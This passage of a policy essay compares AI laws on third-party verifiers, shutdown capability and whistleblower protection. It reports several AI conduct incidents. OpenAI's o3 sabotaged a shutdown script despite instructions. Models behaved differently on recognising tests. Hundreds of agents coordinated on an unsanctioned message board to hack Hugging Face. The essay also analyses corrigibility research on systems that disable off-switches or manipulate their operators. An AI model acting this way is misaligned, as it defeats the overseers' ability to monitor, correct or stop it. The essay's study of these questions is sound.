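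| Who accredits | Nobody, though the auditor must have shown competence | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Access | Records, staff and systems reasonably needed; the developer may restrict copying and note-taking | The same materials on request; security rules must be "narrowly tailored" |
| After a bad result | The developer publishes a redacted report; the government can seek fines for breaking the framework | The government gets the report at once; an imminent danger can lead to an emergency order |

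The compliance auditor would answer a fairly narrow question, whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its framework, and would list and explain any important departures. Such an audit would have suited the dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers, because the auditor could have read the unredacted records and reported whether the company had assigned any tiers.

The licensed verifier's job would be much broader. It would judge whether a developer's precautions achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", including for models the company used only internally. The bill defines acceptable to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would therefore have to weigh, for example, possible new medicines against the chance of a cyberattack. Shevlane and colleagues had proposed tests that could inform this decision, but no existing test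 can determine whether the benefits outweigh the risk.

The FRONTIER Act differs most from SB 53 in who decides how much risk is acceptable. SB 53 leaves that decision to each developer, while the FRONTIER Act would give it to a private firm, which would use methods the government had approved when it licensed the firm.

A verifier would send a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer couldn't withhold bad news. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it had done or planned to do about the recommendations. The verifier would then have seven days to give its opinion of that response, and the developer would send the opinion to the government within 30 days of the original report. If a change between reports made an earlier finding no longer true, the verifier would have to say so within seven days. It would have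 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce about an imminent catastrophic risk.

But the section on verifiers does not explicitly require developers to carry out the verifiers' recommendations. The bill provides fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access, failing to respond or misleading the government. A developer that replied on time but declined to change anything would have met those requirements. The bill calls for regulations on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which the Under Secretary could use to try to close this gap. The Secretary could also restrict a model if the danger were imminent. If a risk were serious but not imminent, an unfavorable assessment would influence the developer mainly through publicity and pressure.

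The bill's coverage could also shrink. It uses the 10^26 compute threshold, so verifiers might not have to assess many of the Claude models that Anthropic disclosed in December. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but could not lower them, even though the compute threshold is more likely to need lowering than raising.

The first assessments by licensed verifiers might well begin more than 18 months after enactment. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have to hire a verifier within a year after the first suitable one was licensed. The compliance audits would not require licences and would start within about a year.

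In the meantime, the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on third-party auditing and verification, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The summary names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. Depending on how courts read the clause, Illinois could lose its audit requirement before the first audit takes place.

### Evaluators inside the companies

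Two companies have arranged third-party evaluation without a law requiring it. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

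In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which test AI models or study how they work. Each has agreed with OpenAI on what it will examine. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Embedded evaluators have much more access than ARC Evals had to GPT-4. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that testers who can only send a model questions and read its answers will miss a lot, and that serious audits need access to the model's inner workings and to records of how the developer built it. Because embedded evaluators work among a company's employees, they can also notice when written procedures aren't followed, so they can do some auditing as well as testing.

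The comparison with bank examiners makes METR's arrangement with Anthropic look stronger than it is. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't end their visits because it dislikes their findings. METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer that refused access could face daily fines, and federal or state officials could challenge an excessive redaction. But the bill has been in committee since July, while METR's staff are already at work.

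### Who should choose and pay the verifier

Arthur Andersen's failure at Enron is the familiar warning about auditors who depend on their clients, but a two-year experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues provides better evidence. They studied Gujarat, an industrial state in India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. When factories chose and paid the auditors, reports often put pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

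The FRONTIER Act includes part of this remedy. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings, much as the researchers repeated the measurements in Gujarat. Verifiers would have to show their independence from the AI industry and disclose their funding, and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report on them every year. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended a proper fix, so it would have a reason to report problems frankly.

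Developers would still choose their verifiers, and nothing in the section on verification stops them from replacing one after a critical report. Only a few companies would meet the highest spending and revenue tests, and a verifier with, say, six possible customers would be reluctant to offend any of them. Clark and Hadfield's market depends on private regulators fearing the loss of their licence more than losing clients, which looks doubtful when there are so few clients.

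Congress could adopt the rest of the Gujarat remedy fairly cheaply. The Under Secretary could assign verifiers to the largest developers and pay them from a fee charged to all of those developers. Companies could no longer choose a verifier they trusted with their secrets, which is a real drawback, but the bill already lets them impose security rules. Alternatively, government employees could do the testing, as they would under the rival SAFE AI Act.

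Fathom avoids one conflict of interest by taking no donations from corporations, and METR has not charged AI companies for its evaluations. But career prospects can also affect evaluators' independence, because the field is small and people move around in it. The author notes to *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report by Singer and colleagues, illustrate this. Dean Ball, one of its advisers, now works at OpenAI, and Conrad Stosz, one of its writers, is at Transluce, which is now an OpenAI assessor. None of this suggests that anyone acted improperly, but banning evaluators from owning shares in a client wouldn't stop them from hoping to work there later.

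### Too few people who can do it

If six developers fell into the top tier, verifiers would owe the government at least 12 regular reports a year. That number is manageable, but each report would require people who understand biological weapons, hacking, machine learning and corporate controls, and who would turn down an AI company's salary to do the work. METR is already working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Singer and colleagues conclude that even California, which requires far less, "will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

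The FRONTIER Act would let a verifier subcontract specialist work while remaining responsible for the result. An accounting firm, for example, might check the company's controls itself and hire biologists for the rest. This is sensible, but it could also encourage general consultants to get licensed before they have found the experts they need.

The government would need experts too, to judge whether each applicant's methods were any good. For the June draft, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* lists $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, extra fees from verifiers and developers, and permission to pay technical experts more than the civil service scale allows. The July bill moved licensing to a new Under Secretary, and its sponsors' summary mentions no comparable budget. A LessWrong post's title, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing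 Office*, seems a fair description, which is odd for a plan that relies on the government to keep private verifiers honest.

The White House may test the supply of auditors sooner. Its Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced in October, has until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors. Less than three months is little time to train new evaluators, so the most likely candidates are people who already work with the companies.

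### Tests that may not show enough

When Shevlane and colleagues proposed evaluation, they warned about its limits. A tester can show that a model has an ability by getting the model to use it. Failing to do so is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because a better prompt or more training might bring it out. Models have since also become good at recognising tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from ordinary use far better than chance, though not yet as well as people. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the evaluator learns little about how it will behave elsewhere.

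Supporters of licensing reply that this is why Congress shouldn't write particular tests into law. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, praises the bill for letting verifiers judge each framework instead of fixing detailed technical standards that would soon be out of date. The Under Secretary would have to withdraw a verifier's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete.

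Private regulation addresses the worry about outdated tests better than the worry about tests that never worked. In Clark and Hadfield's scheme, the government would judge private regulators by measuring outcomes, which could work for common accidents. But if catastrophes are rare, officials could learn almost nothing from several years without one about whether a regulator was competent or lucky. They would have to judge its methods directly, which requires the same immature science that the tests depend on.

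The FRONTIER Act would limit a licensed verifier's liability for a bad judgement. Victims of a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of misconduct from an older federal law that protects suppliers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. A reasonable argument for this limit is that no small nonprofit could insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster, and the most careful evaluators might refuse the work without protection. But the fear of losing a licence then has to provide most of the deterrence that the fear of lawsuits provides in ordinary auditing.

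These problems are a weak argument against the yearly compliance audit. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it had promised, gave the results to the right executive and delayed the release when its own rules required it, all without knowing how to measure deception. Auditors would still depend on employees to tell them what the records left out, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. California could have required such audits from the start of SB 53, and Illinois will have them from 2028 unless Congress stops it.

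Using licensed verifiers is riskier. Their reports would give the government information it now gets mostly from the companies, which may be useful even if the tests are crude. The risk is that a favourable report will be treated as proof that a model was safe, which the bill's cost-benefit standard encourages. A verifier could more honestly report what it tested, what it found and how the model's behaviour might have misled it, and leave the decision about acceptable risk to an official whom voters can eventually remove.

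## Shutdown capability

An official who decides that a model is too dangerous needs someone who can turn it off. Ordinary software is easy to turn off, but AI safety researchers expected this to get harder, because a system that is good at pursuing a goal will usually achieve less of it once it stops running. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. The robot only has to work out that shutdown gets in the way of the task for this to matter, even if it has no fear of death.

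### Corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, is the best-known statement of the problem. It defines a corrigible system as one that cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. Such a system also doesn't deceive its operators, repairs its safety mechanisms or reports that they have broken, and passes these properties on to any new system it builds.

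A designer might give the system points for shutting down, counted toward the same total it works to maximise. If shutdown earns too few points, the system has a reason to disable the shutdown button, and if it earns too many, the system has a reason to make people press it, perhaps by frightening them. Armstrong had suggested making shutdown worth exactly as much as continuing. If finishing the task is worth 100 points and shutdown is worth nothing, the designer adds 100 points whenever someone presses the button, and the system gains nothing by influencing the choice. But the system then has no reason to keep the button working, and might build helpers that ignore it. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their conditions.

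### The off-switch game

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues tried making the machine uncertain about its goal. In *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much the human wants it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The robot's payoff is whatever the outcome is worth to the human.

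Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Its options have these expected values:

act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

switch itself off: 0

propose and wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is the robot's best choice because the human knows what the action is worth and will block it if it is bad. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone, even if the designer adds no reward for shutdown.

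This depends on the robot being unsure and the human judging well. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which beats acting only while *e* is below 0.4. If the robot is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10*e*, so the robot does better to act without asking if the human errs more than 1 per cent of the time. The robot's confidence may also be misplaced. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that a robot can wrongly ignore the switch if its designers gave it a faulty account of what people might want.

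### A duty about equipment

SB 1047's shutdown requirement covered the company's equipment and did not address the model's incentives. Before training a covered model, a developer had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". The final bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training, any "covered model controlled by a developer", and all derivatives, including unmodified copies, that the developer controlled. A company could have met this requirement with good access controls, a rehearsed procedure and staff who knew when to use it.

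SB 1047's shutdown clause did not cover whether a model would interfere with a shutdown. In May 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, although the testers had told it to allow the shutdown. OpenAI could still have complied with the clause, because it could turn off the servers.

Legislators had good reason to regulate equipment, because an inspector can watch a company turn off a computing cluster. Nobody can inspect a model and certify that it has no incentive to resist shutdown, and a statute could not sensibly require a property that researchers didn't know how to build.

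The change of meaning weakens the case that the clause came from research on corrigibility, although that research predates the bill. The sponsor's interest in loss of control is well documented, and the Assembly privacy committee's staff wrote of shutting down "rogue models". But the staff named no source for the clause in their analysis, and people wanted to be able to stop dangerous machines long before anyone studied corrigibility. Another part of the bill, which required developers to describe the conditions under which they would carry out a shutdown, looks more like the companies' scaling policies.

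### Copies outside the developer's control

Some developers, such as Meta with its Llama models, publish their models' weights for anyone to use. A developer can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded, so a shutdown duty that included those copies would in practice have banned open release. Wiener and the Assembly committee changed the definition several times to address this problem.

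| Version of SB 1047 | What a full shutdown had to stop | Copies that other people had downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | All copies and derivatives in the "custody, control, or possession of a person" | Included, on a literal reading |
| 5 June 2024 | Those held by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster | Excluded if they came with a standard licence that nobody had negotiated |
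| Committee rewrite, 18 June 2024 | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives the developer controlled | Excluded as derivatives |
| Final bill, August 2024 | Training, and models and derivatives the developer controlled | Excluded |

The February text was the worst for open models, because the bill defined a "person" as almost any individual or organisation. A developer could avoid the shutdown duty only by making a positive safety determination.

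The 5 June text exempted models whose licence was "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis", meaning an open licence. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exclusions were "unnecessarily difficult to interpret". Committee staff evidently agreed that the definition needed work and rewrote it two weeks later. They explained that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model, without putting anything in the model itself.

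The rewrite covered derivatives only if they were "controlled by a developer", but it put no such limit on "a covered model". The better reading already excluded a copy on a student's computer, because an unmodified copy counted as a derivative. The final bill extended the wording about developer control to covered models.

### The "kill switch" dispute

The phrase "kill switch" was in use well before SB 1047. In 2016 the BBC reported that Google was developing a "kill switch" for AI, after Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind published a paper on interrupting a learning system without teaching it to avoid interruption. In May 2024 CNBC used the phrase for the Seoul signatories' promise to halt development if they couldn't reduce the risks.

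On 18 June 2024, the Assembly committee's staff wrote that the bill required shutdown capabilities only for models that developers "themselves control". They said open-source users could "rest easy" because the models they downloaded would contain no "immutable kill switch". In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, published in *Fortune* on 6 August, Li (2024) claimed that every model over a certain threshold would have to include a kill switch, which the staff had already denied. She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if they feared that the programs they had downloaded "will be deleted".

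Li's description would have been a fair reading of the February bill, but it was wrong by August, because the developer's duty no longer covered downloaded copies and had never required a mechanism inside the model. Her worry about deletion was slightly better founded, because until the amendments of 15 August the bill explicitly allowed a court to order the deletion of a model and its weights after harm or an imminent threat. But the order would have bound the company that broke the law and couldn't have erased files on other people's machines.

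Another clause, which Li didn't mention, would have required the operator of a large computing cluster to be able to shut down the machines of any customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. Few academics rent that much, but a well-funded startup might have, and the cloud company could then have stopped its work on an open model, no matter who had made the model.

The staff were right about downloads, but "rest easy" was too strong. The bill banned releasing a model if it or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk, including derivatives the developer didn't control. A company that can't recall its weights has to be more certain they are safe before it publishes them, so Meta might have kept a future model closed. Open-source programmers could then have lost access to new models, even though the bill didn't affect the ones they had already downloaded. Li's opening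 objection, about a developer's liability for what others did with its model, comes closer to this problem than her objection to the kill switch.

The exclusion made the clause workable but less protective, because it left out the copies that are hardest to stop. Neither Li nor the staff discussed this drawback.

Li's version spread quickly. The state Chamber of Commerce promoted it the next day in CalChamber's *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. In Germany, heise online's *Godmother of AI worries about Californian AI law* listed a kill switch obligation among the bill's differences from the EU AI Act, although that act also has a stop button provision. An article quoted on Astral Codex Ten reports that Nancy Pelosi's statement against the bill and a letter from members of Congress both cited Li's essay. The same article calls Li's claim false and complains that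 nobody mentioned her AI startup, which had funding from Andreessen Horowitz, an opponent of the bill. This funding may explain why some people distrusted her, but it doesn't affect what the definition meant.

In *Dear Fei-Fei*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus replied that, as he understood the latest version of the bill, the shutdown requirement didn't apply to open models once they had left the original developer's control. He was right, but a correction that depends on the definition of a derivative spreads more slowly than a phrase like "kill switch". Newsom didn't give the shutdown clause as a reason for his veto.

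### SB 53 leaves it out

Wiener did not put a shutdown duty in SB 53. In July 2025 the Assembly privacy committee proposed a much weaker substitute, a requirement that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control after a critical incident. Staff stressed in the California Legislature's July analysis that this was "a disclosure requirement only", so a developer with no such ability could have complied by saying so.

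By September, even the disclosure requirement was gone. The California Legislature's later analysis lists "simplifying disclosure requirements" among the changes made to satisfy opponents, and dropping the shutdown disclosure was probably part of that. The law requires large developers to describe how they respond to critical safety incidents, and a company can choose to include its shutdown procedure in that description.

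### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) revived the duty in Congress with the AI Kill Switch Act, which uses Li's name for it. The week before, Hugging Face had announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the agent was a combination of OpenAI models, one of them unreleased. OpenAI said the break-in happened during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking.

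The incident drew attention to the bill but probably did not shape its wording. The draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website is time-stamped 13 July, ten days before the bill was introduced and at the start of the week in which Hugging Face made its announcement. Two AI safety groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill when it came out, but there is no record that either helped draft it.

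The bill would work through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. Within 90 days of enactment, CISA would have to require companies to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop a model from running
- cut off all its users
- suspend a particular account or pattern of use that posed a risk
- shut the model down

CISA would also have to consider a graduated approach, in which a company might first slow a model, disable one of its abilities or move customers to an earlier version. Like SB 1047's final text, the bill accounts for the harm a sudden shutdown could do to critical infrastructure.

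SB 1047 would have left the decision to shut down a model to the developer unless a court intervened. The Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown or a milder measure, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to confirm that it had obeyed and preserve the model's weights for investigators to study. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could then go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. The SAFE AI Act, a rival bill, also provides for emergency halting orders.

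The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, so an alarming test result would not be enough. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) gives the sponsors' broader description, in which the power applies to a system that "can cause catastrophic harm".

Covered incidents under the bill include unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a model down, concealment by a model from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and loss of control. These triggers bring the bill closer to corrigibility than SB 1047's shutdown clause, because resistance by a model would have legal consequences even if nobody died. The bill would require developers to report the resistance within 15 days and would give the government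 the power to respond, but it would not require developers to train models that don't resist.

All of these triggers apply only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The exception makes sense, since testers deliberately provoke models into hiding things and resisting shutdown, and CISA doesn't need a report each time. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the exception may cover that attack. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents reached another company's computers. The bill's definition of red-teaming as work in a "controlled environment" supports that argument, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers would surely point to those words. The bill's sponsor cites the Hugging Face attack to defend the bill, so the text should at least be clear about whether it covers that attack. Congress could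 fix this by ending the exception once a model affects systems outside the test.

The problem in July was also probably not a missing shutdown switch. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI presumably could have stopped them once it knew what they were doing. The bill would require companies to be able to stop a model, but not to monitor it for behavior that would call for stopping it.

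Developers of hosted models can already shut them down, as an episode the month before shows. In June, Roll Call reports, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. The government therefore had one legal but clumsy way to take a model offline. The Kill Switch Act would offer more precise measures and a route of appeal, which may be more useful than the shutdown power itself.

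The bill covers companies that provide a model through a hosted service or similar channel and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. A company that only publishes weights for download would probably fall outside it, so the bill largely avoids the dispute that hurt SB 1047. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, describes an interview in which Lieu spoke of "advanced closed-weight models" when he urged Congress to act.

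The model must also have cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. If only the final training run counts, the bill would not cover most of the Claude models that Anthropic trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. CISA would have to update the definitions within 90 days and every year after, so it could correct this without new legislation.

California may also revisit the subject. Newsweek reported in 2026 that Newsom wanted the state to have the power to shut down "rogue" AI.

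### The European stop button

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, contains the oldest shutdown provision in these laws. It applies to "high-risk" systems, a category based mostly on how a system is used. Examples include software that ranks job applicants or controls safety equipment. The supplier must design the system so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

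The stop button in the EU's AI Act is for the customer's staff, whereas SB 1047's shutdown clause was for the developer, and the Kill Switch Act adds a government official. A hospital employee could use the button to stop one malfunctioning system, but other hospitals' copies would keep running. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models does not require a stop button, although the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

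The source of Article 14 is easier to establish than the source of SB 1047's clause. The Commission wrote in the explanatory memorandum to its proposal that it had derived the requirements for high-risk systems from the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which its High-Level Expert Group had published in 2019. The guidelines' checklist for developers includes whether they have provided a "stop button or procedure to safely abort an operation". Article 14 shares wording with this item, which further supports the link.

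The stop button in the guidelines very probably comes from machine safety. EU law has required emergency stop devices on most industrial machines since its first machinery directive, in 1989. The Commission's 2020 white paper on AI, published between the guidelines and the AI Act proposal, gave a stop button in a driverless car as an example. "Safe state", which negotiators added after 2021, is a term from safety engineering, where it matters because a machine that stops partway through a movement can be more dangerous than one that finishes. The Commission also proposed new machinery rules on the same day as the AI Act. None of this proves that the expert group copied the machinery directive, and emergency stops were probably familiar enough that its members didn't need to.

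The guidelines' stop button does not address why a machine might resist being shut down, and European factory workers had used such buttons for decades. AI safety researchers could still have had some influence, since Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety research, was one of the expert group's 52 members.

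## Whistleblower protection

Employees of an AI company are usually the first to learn that one of its models is dangerous, and a government can't stop a dangerous model it doesn't know about. SB 1047, SB 53 and several federal bills therefore protect employees who report dangers. The idea could have come from employment law, which has protected whistleblowers for decades, or from a scandal at OpenAI in May and June 2024. The dates of the bill texts largely show which it was.

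### The OpenAI agreements and the Right to Warn letter

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher at OpenAI, resigned in the spring of 2024. He wrote on LessWrong that he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most tasks). In May the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. The agreement also barred signers from mentioning that it existed, and employees who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned.

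Kokotajlo had refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. He estimated on LessWrong that it made up at least 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after the press coverage.

On 4 June thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published the "Right to Warn" letter. They asked AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked the companies to promise not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower law did little to protect them because it deals with illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were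 "not yet regulated".

### The clause in the February bill

SB 1047 protected whistleblowers when Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024, more than three months before Vox's report. Under that version, developers could not stop employees from telling the Attorney General about breaches of the bill's safety duties, or retaliate against those who did. DLA Piper's *California's SB-1047* (2024), a client note dated 20 February, listed the protection. Wiener told an Assembly hearing in June that it had been there "since the very beginning", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024).

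The February text also cites its source, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which is California's general whistleblower law. Both prohibitions begin with "Pursuant to" and a reference to that section. The clause reads like ordinary employment law, and it refers to neighbouring sections of the same code for remedies and notices to staff.

The clause added very little to the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that section 1102.5 already protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law to a government agency or a superior. SB 1047 would have made its safety duties state law, so section 1102.5 would have covered reports of violations. In a separate commentary, the Institute concludes that an AI law protecting only reports of illegality would "likely be redundant" in California.

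California also had the Silenced No More Act, which since 2022 has let workers talk about discrimination and harassment even if they have signed a nondisclosure agreement. One of its co-sponsors, Ifeoma Ozoma, wrote a handbook for whistleblowers in the technology industry, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The act would not have helped an employee who wanted to warn people about a model, and the February clause doesn't cite it.

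AI safety researchers had also suggested whistleblower protection before the bill. In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues listed it among the ways regulators could learn what developers were doing. Their suggestion might explain why such a clause was wanted in a bill on frontier models, but no drafter or sponsor has said so, and the paper contained no wording to copy.

The OpenAI scandal changed the bill. On 18 June 2024 the Assembly privacy committee recorded Wiener's promise to expand the protection. According to the digest of the final bill, the expanded clause also bound the developer's contractors and subcontractors, and employees could go to the Labor Commissioner as well as the Attorney General. They could also report that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm without alleging that the developer had broken a rule. The letter's signatories had complained that employees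 lacked protection for such reports.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, told The Markup that she had helped add the protections because insiders felt muzzled by punitive nondisclosure agreements. A weaker version, taken from the Labor Code, was already in the bill before her committee saw it, so she slightly overstated her role. But her statement links the expanded protections to the nondisclosure scandal, and therefore to people who worried about catastrophic risk.

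### Dangers that break no law

Whistleblower laws interfere with a company's right to choose its staff and keep its secrets. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives the usual justification that the public has an interest in enforcing its laws. An employee who reports a crime can point to the statute, but one who thinks a lawful product is too dangerous is disagreeing with the employer and may be wrong. Kokotajlo acknowledged this when he told The Markup that some worried people would be wrong and others right.

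A rule that protects only reports of legal violations leaves out many of the most serious warnings about AI. In early 2024, no general American law required a company to test whether its model could help somebody make a biological weapon. An employee who learned that the company had skipped the test would have had no violation to report. That July, former OpenAI employees took their complaint about the company's nondisclosure agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose job is to protect investors.

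Sayidali and colleagues give a more recent, hypothetical example of an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected that person. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only from government employees.

A legislature can protect more whistleblowers by covering reports of danger as well as reports of lawbreaking, or by making more of the dangerous conduct illegal. SB 1047 would have done both. SB 53 doesn't ban the release of dangerous models, so employees depend more on the right to report a danger.

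Either approach works only for the models a law covers. Kokotajlo said SB 1047 would have prevented an incident he witnessed in 2022, or led someone to report it. Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without approval. His claim seems wrong, because a model from 2022 would have fallen well below the bill's compute threshold.

### Four versions compared

The European Union's protection for AI whistleblowers comes from the Whistleblower Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2018 after scandals that included Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests and leaks about tax avoidance in Luxembourg. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to breaches of the act. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025.

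| | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Employees of the developer and its contractors | Breaches of the bill; unreasonable risk of critical harm | Attorney General, Labor Commissioner | Court orders under the Labor Code |
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Breaches of the law; specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Attorney General, federal authorities, superiors, colleagues with power to investigate | Court orders and legal fees; damages disputed |
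| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Breaches of federal law; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses | Congress, the Justice Department, superiors | Reinstatement and double back pay |
| EU AI Act, through the 2019 directive | Workers, former workers, contractors, job applicants and others | Breaches of the act | Internal channels, public authorities, and the public in some cases | Compensation; the employer must justify its treatment of the worker |

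Grassley's bill is the broadest of the American texts. Luskin notes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that whistleblowers would need to act in good faith but wouldn't have to prove that anyone had broken a law. Unlike California's texts, the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* also protects reports of any security lapse that could let someone, "including a foreign entity", steal the technology. Its ban on retaliation, as worded in the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, extends to the terms of "post-employment" and so could cover threats to a former employee's equity.

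The European directive covers the most people but protects only reports of breaches of EU law. This limit matters less than it would in America because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that ignores a serious danger will often be in breach.

None of the American texts would have protected Kokotajlo for warning the public. All three protect reports to officials, and two also cover reports inside the company. The letter's signatories wanted protection for going public as a last resort. Only the EU directive offers something like it, for instance when authorities have failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. Some insiders evidently still think going public is what works. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a researcher resigned from Anthropic that month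 with a public warning about existential risk that went viral.

### Whom SB 53 leaves out

Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed SB 53's protection, which had covered any employee, contractor or board member. The signed law protects a "covered employee", defined as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include the theft of model weights that leads to injury, and a loss of control that injures or kills someone.

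Suppose a biologist at a large AI company tests whether new models can guide people through making a pathogen. She finds that one can, and the company releases it without further safeguards. She tells the Attorney General, and the company dismisses her. She is a covered employee under SB 53 because assessing this risk is her job. If she had reasonable cause to believe that the model posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, she doesn't have to show that the company broke the law. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If she shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

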